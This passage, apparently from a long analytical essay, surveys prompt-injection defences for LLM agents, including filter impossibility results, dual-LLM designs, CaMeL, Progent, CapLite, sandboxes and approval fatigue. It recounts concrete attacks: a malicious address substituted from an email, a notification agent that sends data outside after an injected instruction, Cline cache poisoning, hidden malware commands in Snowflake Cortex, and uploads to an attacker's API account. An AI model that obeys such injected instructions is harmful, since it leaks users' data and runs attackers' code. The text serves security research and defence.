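A similar problem arises in a game where a treasure worth 1 is hidden in one of two places. Each player searches one place, and they split the value if both or neither find it. Without advice, each gets 1/2 on average. If the AI tells only the defender where the treasure is, the defender gets 3/4 on average. If it tells both players, each gets 1/2 again. In some other games, revealing only part of the information helps the defender without helping the attacker.

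For the mail assistant, this is another reason to include a draft's recipient in the filter's input, because the wording alone may not show whether the recipient could misuse it.

### How far the proofs reach

Ball and colleagues prove that hard-to-filter models exist by constructing them. These models recover random bits from a prompt and square numbers a billion times, which ordinary models don't do. Ball and colleagues conclude that filtering harmful inputs without access to a model's internals is "in principle, impossible", but Theorem 1 supports this only for a filter that has to work with every possible model. It doesn't rule out a filter that works with a particular model, which is what a developer needs.

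They acknowledge that their models are contrived, but reply that attacks which looked equally artificial have later caused real losses. They cite a flaw in Ethereum contracts that many had considered a theoretical curiosity until someone used it in 2016 to steal over $60 million. The Grok attack in August gives this some support, since a commercial assistant decrypted instructions that a filter couldn't have read without running code. But the web page in that attack had to include an open request for decryption, whereas the models in the proof decrypt without being asked. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) applied the idea to filters that companies had already deployed.

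The proofs also don't give an error rate. Amer and colleagues show that, for any fixed distribution of outputs, there is a filter that blocks all forbidden outputs and almost no permitted ones. It passes the permitted texts on a finite list of likely outputs and blocks everything else. The result doesn't show how to build this filter, but it means undecidability alone doesn't imply that filters must often be wrong.

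However, attackers change the distribution. If a share $\alpha$ of uses comes from attackers, each of those uses gets a forbidden output past the filter with probability $\sigma$, and each such output causes a loss of at least $\lambda$, then the expected loss per use is at least $\alpha\sigma\lambda$. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 100 of a million documents a day are malicious and the detector misses 5% of them. The five missed attacks are only 0.0005% of documents, but if each led the company to pay an $88,000 invoice, it would lose $440,000 a day.

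Pérez-Acle's simulations show the same contrast between ordinary and adversarial cases. He generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, of which 1.6% performed a forbidden action. Running each program for only eight steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones among the longest programs, while 128 steps missed none. He then tested eight checkers, with eight different time limits, against programs written to defeat them. The checker that ran each program for the full time was always right, and the other seven were always wrong.

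Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, looked for a lower limit on the share of harmful answers in practice. They gave filters more chances to query a model and pick a safer answer. The share fell at first, then levelled off above zero for every model and type of filter. This is weak evidence for a fundamental limit, because they used a keyword test to identify harmful answers, and it may have mislabelled some of those that remained.

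According to an announcement by NIST, the US standards agency, a further proof shows that no fixed set of guardrails is robust against every adaptive prompt. NIST draws on the reasoning behind Gödel's incompleteness theorems and recommends continuous monitoring and updates. Updating is sensible, but each new version is still a fixed set of guardrails. An update can close known gaps and force attackers to start over, but how long that delays them is an empirical question.

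### What the theorems leave possible

A provider can get around these results by permitting only outputs from a short approved list. Glukhov and colleagues suggest templates for email summaries, such as a meeting request with slots for the sender, date and topic. The provider can check every template in advance, and an encrypted secret is very unlikely to match one by chance. Ordinary code can fill the slots from data that the model never handles, or limit them to typed fields.

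The choice of template can still carry information. With 16 templates, each answer carries up to four bits, so leaking a random 16-character code of letters and digits takes at least 24 answers. The provider can limit the number of answers, but keeping the list of templates short enough to check makes the assistant less useful.

Theorem 1 doesn't apply to a filter that uses as much computation as the model, since the filter can solve any puzzle that the model can. Ball and colleagues object that such a filter would itself need to be trustworthy, and that a developer who had one could use it in place of the untrusted model. But the filter couldn't always replace the model, because a system can be good at checking answers without being good at writing them. Theorem 1 also covers only filters without access to the model's internals, so it doesn't apply to the probe in Anthropic's newer classifiers,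 which reads the model's activations and may need less computation. Theorem 4 covers filters that read only the prompt and the answer, even if they use as much computation as the model, or more. It doesn't cover a probe that reads activations, but nothing guarantees that a probe will detect every harmful instruction.

The third possibility is to limit what the output can cause. No filter can always tell from a program's text whether it will ever send mail to a stranger. But code that controls the mail service can check the address against an allow-list when the program tries to send something. Amer and colleagues prove that such a monitor can stop every forbidden action without stopping any program that follows the rules. This requires the developer to specify the forbidden actions exactly, and the monitor to see every action before it happens and be able to stop it.

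The guarantee doesn't cover the meaning of what the program sends. If the rule is "send no harmful message", the monitor has to judge the message before delivery, so it has the same limits as any other filter. Pérez-Acle therefore advises rule writers to require something visible, such as a call to an audit tool before the first write. For the mail assistant, code can use its own records to check the rule "get the user's approval of this exact text and address before sending", but not "never send anything the user would regret".

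## Limiting the damage when every filter fails

Some attacks will get past any filter, so a developer can plan for the model eventually obeying one by limiting what it is able to do. The basic rule, least privilege, is to give each part of a system only the permissions its task needs. The mail assistant can summarise the inbox without sending anything, so the program can leave the send tool out of that session. An email may still contain an instruction to forward a contract, but the model has no way to carry it out.

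Permissions can also depend on whose text the model is reading. David C recommends reducing a model's privileges to those of the party whose text it is processing, a rule that came out of an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. A stranger can't search the user's archive, so a model that has just read a stranger's email can't either. But many useful tasks combine reading with acting, such as "Reply to everyone who asked for a price".

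A program can allow some of these tasks by fixing the plan before the model reads anything untrusted. The model sees only the user's request and lists the tool calls it needs, and the program runs only those calls. An email then can't add a step, but it can still supply the values that the steps use. If the plan is to find Maria's address in an email and write to her, whoever wrote the email chooses where the message goes.

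### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting the assistant in two. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary code, passes values between them. A request to summarise the latest email takes three steps:

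1. The privileged model asks for the email. The controller fetches it, stores it as `VAR1`, and tells the model only that name.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of `VAR1`. The controller gives the actual text to the quarantined model and stores the answer as `VAR2`.
3. The privileged model asks the controller to display `VAR2`, and the controller shows it to the user.

An injection in the email can take over the quarantined model, but the privileged model never receives the quarantined model's output unless it is a value from a fixed list, such as a spam label. Code can check such a value, and it carries too little information to contain a command.

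Willison called his solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single bug that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. An attacker could also use an injected answer to persuade the user to copy private data and paste it into the attacker's website.

Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) found another gap. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send Bob a document and says Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model extracts the address, but an injection in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model then sends the document to whatever address the variable contains.

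### One request through CaMeL

Their own system, CaMeL, closes this gap by tracking where each value came from. The privileged model writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python, and a special interpreter runs it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the design with a request much like this one to the mail assistant: "Find Maria's address in the latest email from the office and remind her about tomorrow's meeting." The model might write:

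```
mail = latest_email(sender="office")
address = quarantined_model("Find Maria's address", mail, returns=EmailAddress)
send_email(to=address, subject="Tomorrow",
           body="Just a reminder that we're meeting tomorrow.")
```

The interpreter runs the first line and tags the email as untrusted. It then gives the email to the quarantined model, which returns an address. The address gets the same tag because it came from the email. These tags, called capabilities in CaMeL, can also record who may read a value. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes as an ordinary Python function. The policy for `send_email` might accept an address that the user typed or saved in the contacts, and ask the user about any other.

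If the email contains an instruction to forward the latest contract, the attack fails because no line of the program fetches a contract. The instruction may affect the quarantined model's output, but the model can only return an email address.

A cleverer attacker gives a false address for Maria. The quarantined model returns it in the correct form, and the plan continues until a policy check detects an unknown address tagged as untrusted. The program then pauses for the user's approval. Even if the user approves, the attacker receives only the reminder. In a similar example, *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) notes that an injection can't alter the subject or body, because the planning model wrote both before the program opened the email.

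CaMeL doesn't prevent false summaries. If the user asks what emails came in this morning, the program fetches them, has the quarantined model summarise them, and displays the result. A fraudster's email can make the model describe a fake invoice as a routine payment that the finance team has approved. Every step follows the plan, no policy forbids showing the user a summary, and the user may then pay. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL's designers explicitly leave this kind of harm out of scope.

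Debenedetti and colleagues also leaked data from CaMeL through side channels. For example, private data can affect whether a program stops with an error, so an attacker who can tell whether it stopped learns something about the data.

### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL's guarantee can fail when several agents work together, even if each one runs CaMeL. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a coordinating agent gets data from a database agent and passes it to a notification agent. The user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack, but the database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address.

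The first two agents handled this text as data. But the coordinator put the summary into its instruction to the notification agent, which treats instructions as the user's words. So the notification agent wrote a program that sent both the Slack message and the email. The test had no policy on recipients, but one might not have helped, because the notification agent would have treated the address as trusted.

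Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains tool output. In their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with the separate channels.

### Rules on tool calls

Developers have to rebuild an agent to use CaMeL. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) leaves the agent as it is and checks each tool call against a list of rules. A rule names a tool, sets conditions on its arguments, and allows or forbids matching calls. For example, a rule can allow Slack messages only to the user's own account. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

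Since the right rules depend on the task, a language model writes them from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent works. Suppose the user asks the agent to do everything in Alice's to-do email. The first rules allow only a search for that email. The to-do list includes posting a summary of recent mail to Slack, so the model proposes rules that allow reading mail and posting to Slack. If another email contains an injection, the model may propose a rule that allows forwarding the inbox.

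A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares the old and new rules. If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that the rules $P$ allow, Progent automatically accepts new rules $P'$ only if

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P).$$

Anything that would allow more calls needs approval, so an injection can't extend the agent's permissions unnoticed. But the to-do list and the injection both lead to a request for more permissions, and the approver has to tell which request came from which.

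When GPT-4o served as the agent and also wrote the rules, Progent cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. The program automatically approved every extension of the rules there to simulate a careless user, so the 1.0% measures how well the model wrote the rules and doesn't test the solver's guarantee. The initial rules alone, which the model wrote before reading any untrusted text, reduced attack success to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every extension, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates needed approval.

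### A small model writes its own rules

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues repeated the test using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, as both the agent and the rule writer. They used eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo applications and ran everything three times. They also wrote an adaptive attack that presented the malicious action as a necessary, pre-approved step, to try to get the rule-writing model to allow it.

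| Application | Attack success without Progent | With Progent | With Progent, adaptive attack | Tasks completed under attack, without and with Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% → 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% → 20.8% |
| Workspace (mail, calendar, files) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 56.3% → 28.5% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% → 27.1% |

Progent blocked most attacks, but the agent completed far fewer tasks and needed about 15 times as many model calls. The adaptive attack succeeded less often than the standard one, perhaps because its gentler wording also made the agent less likely to obey. On Slack, the two rates amount to 13 and 5 successes in 120 attempts. Narisetty and colleagues tried only one adaptive template and stress that the result is preliminary. They work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on this kind of design. In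 Ma and colleagues' AutoDojo tests, system-level defences also held up better than detectors.

The test provides little evidence about the mail assistant. No attack worked in Workspace, the application most like it, even without Progent, so Progent's only measurable effect there was to halve the number of completed tasks.

*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) reports a larger test, run in November with 15 open-weight models, most of them small. Each model had to write whatever its defence relied on, such as Progent's rules or CaMeL's programs.

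| Defence | Harmless tasks completed | Successful attacks in 13,935 attempts | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 2,322 | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 676 | 63,400 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 20 | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 0 | 17,100 |

The two older systems, Progent and CaMeL, fail in different ways. If a model writes a Progent rule that is too broad, an attack gets through, as happened with 14 of the 15 models. If it writes a faulty CaMeL program, the task fails but the data stays safe. One model produced no working CaMeL program in 68% of cases. Attack success with Progent rose from 3.0% with the smallest Qwen3 model to 14.2% with the largest, because the larger models carried out more of the injected instructions and their rules didn't offset this.

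In CapLite, Xu and colleagues' own system, code sets the rules instead of the model. The code works out from each tool's description which fields determine whom or what an action affects, such as a recipient or an amount. The model commits to its actions before reading anything untrusted, and code runs them only if the user's request contains the exact value for each of those fields. If the user writes "Send it to Maria" but her address appears only in an email, CapLite asks the user to confirm. It does not protect the text of the message in this way.

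### Lost tasks, unwritten policies and vague requests

Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL with OpenAI's o3 completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent, and used almost three times as many tokens. Peters-Gill and colleagues found a larger drop on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks for several agents. Using CaMeL in each agent lowered task success by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the strongest two, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Tasks are harder partly because the planning model has to write code for tool results it hasn't seen.

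Someone also has to write and maintain the policies. An address book can serve as the mail assistant's policy for recipients, but a company would need other policies for calendars, shared files and payments. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says that he still hasn't fully figured out Amazon's cloud permission system and that any design requiring ordinary users to think about such policies makes him nervous.

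Some requests don't contain enough information to set a policy. "Deal with whatever is in my inbox", for example, doesn't authorise any specific action, so a strict system has to ask about every one. Even a narrower request, such as adding an event to the calendar if someone emails to ask for a meeting, lets the sender decide whether the assistant acts. A better interpreter won't solve this, because the user hasn't decided what to allow.

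### What a person can usefully approve

Most of these systems ask the user when the policy doesn't settle a case. Willison predicted in 2023 that users would learn to click "OK" to everything as fast as possible, and Anthropic now has figures on this. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. In the August study, testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands overall, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users.

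People learn to approve permission prompts without reading them carefully, because almost every prompt is harmless and reading it delays the work. Many also turn the prompts off. By Anthropic's count, 62% of users had used the mode that skips permission checks or had clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Some of these rejections are surely about the plan's quality rather than safety. Still, the difference suggests that people pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones.

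Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, therefore count approvals as a cost alongside lost tasks. Their measure is

$$\text{TCR@}k = \frac{\text{tasks completed with at most } k \text{ approvals each}}{\text{all tasks}}.$$

Earlier studies reported that deterministic defences reduced task completion by up to 30%. Kolluri and colleagues object that those studies measured the protected agent's task completion with no human approvals (TCR@0), but compared it with an unprotected agent that in practice would need a person to approve every important action. Their own agent knows the policies and takes them into account when planning, which cut approvals on AgentDojo by a factor of up to 1.9.

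The system can also ask the user to endorse a whole email instead of each action. If an email contains ten errands, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. But the user has to notice one malicious errand among nine genuine ones, and if they miss it, they authorise all ten. The study assumed that people approve correctly and didn't test whether they would spot an injection.

The confirmation prompt for a message to Maria should show the full address, where the address came from, the final text, and any attachments. CaMeL's tags would let the program add, for example, "This address comes from an email you received today. You have never written to it." Ordinary code should write this notice, because a model misled by the attacker would repeat the attacker's description of the action. A user who doesn't know Maria's address still can't tell whether it is correct, and would have to check with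 her some other way.

### Sandboxes for coding agents

Willison, in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, discusses an attack on Snowflake's Cortex agent, which had a list of commands considered safe to run without asking the user. The list included a common command for displaying files, and an injection in a project's documentation used that command to hide another, which downloaded and ran malware. Willison distrusts all such lists and prefers to assume that a command can do anything its process is allowed to do.

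A sandbox sets limits on the process itself. The agent runs in a container, which has its own view of the files and network, or in a virtual machine, which has its own operating system as well. The limits also apply to every program the agent starts, so they contain a command even if nobody understands what it does. After his attack on Claude Code's auto mode, Rehberger advised users to run unattended agents this way, restrict and monitor their network access, and keep home folders, login keys and cloud credentials out of their reach.

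The network limits need as much care as they do for a web page. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could contact only a short list of domains, but the list included Anthropic's own API. PromptArmor's injection supplied the attacker's API key, and the agent uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account. A proxy outside the sandbox could prevent this by accepting only requests made with the user's key.

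Files that leave the sandbox can carry an attack. The developers of Cline, a coding tool, had an agent sort bug reports, which anyone could file. The agent could run commands, and its environment didn't contain the credentials for publishing new versions, but it shared a cache of installed packages with the nightly release process, which had those credentials. The security researcher Adnan Khan showed that an injection in a bug report's title could replace the cached files and so reach the release process. Before Cline fixed the flaw, someone used it to publish a version that also installed OpenClaw. Like the mail assistant's memory, the cache let untrusted output from one session become trusted input to another.

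A sandbox also can't protect what the agent needs for its work. If the agent can read a company's source code and has to download packages, an attacker may be able to get the code out.

### Whether anything less counts as security

Willison argues that "99% is a failing grade" in application security because attackers will look for the remaining 1%. He calls CaMeL the first credible defence he has seen that doesn't just add more AI. Narisetty and colleagues argue that databases and browsers became safer when developers fixed the structure of queries and pages, after attempts to recognise malicious text had failed. On this view, training and detectors reduce the number of incidents, but only a limit that holds whatever the model does counts as security.

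Companies that sell general-purpose agents object that such limits remove what customers are paying for. Advocates of the restrictive designs partly agree. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere who say their designs deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer-service employee who will sometimes believe a lying customer, so the employer caps refunds as well as training its staff. OpenAI says its training defeats most of the attacks it knows of, and it adds sandboxes, confirmation prompts and its URL check for the rest.

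Anthropic argues that auto mode should be compared with what users do now. Among flagged Claude Code sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with testers, since users choose their own mode and a model graded the harm. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

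Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts, and that training has made attacks much harder. He cites a public challenge in which 6,000 emailed attempts failed to get a secret out of an OpenClaw assistant running Claude Opus 4.6. He still wouldn't deploy a system where one successful injection could do irreversible damage, because a better attacker might still succeed.

The two sides agree on much of the evidence and differ mainly over how much risk is acceptable. Willison's standard makes sense for payments and mail to new recipients, where one successful attack can do serious harm and a developer can write an exact rule. But CaMeL, one of the strict designs, doesn't guarantee that a summary is true, so a model that resists manipulation is still useful there. Narisetty and colleagues also warn that researchers have barely tested these designs against strong adaptive attackers.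 Such tests can find errors in the code and the policies, though they can't overturn a guarantee that follows from the design.

The companies' argument justifies open-ended access only for tasks that need it. A coding agent may have to run commands that nobody could list in advance, but a mail assistant doesn't need its send tool to summarise the inbox.
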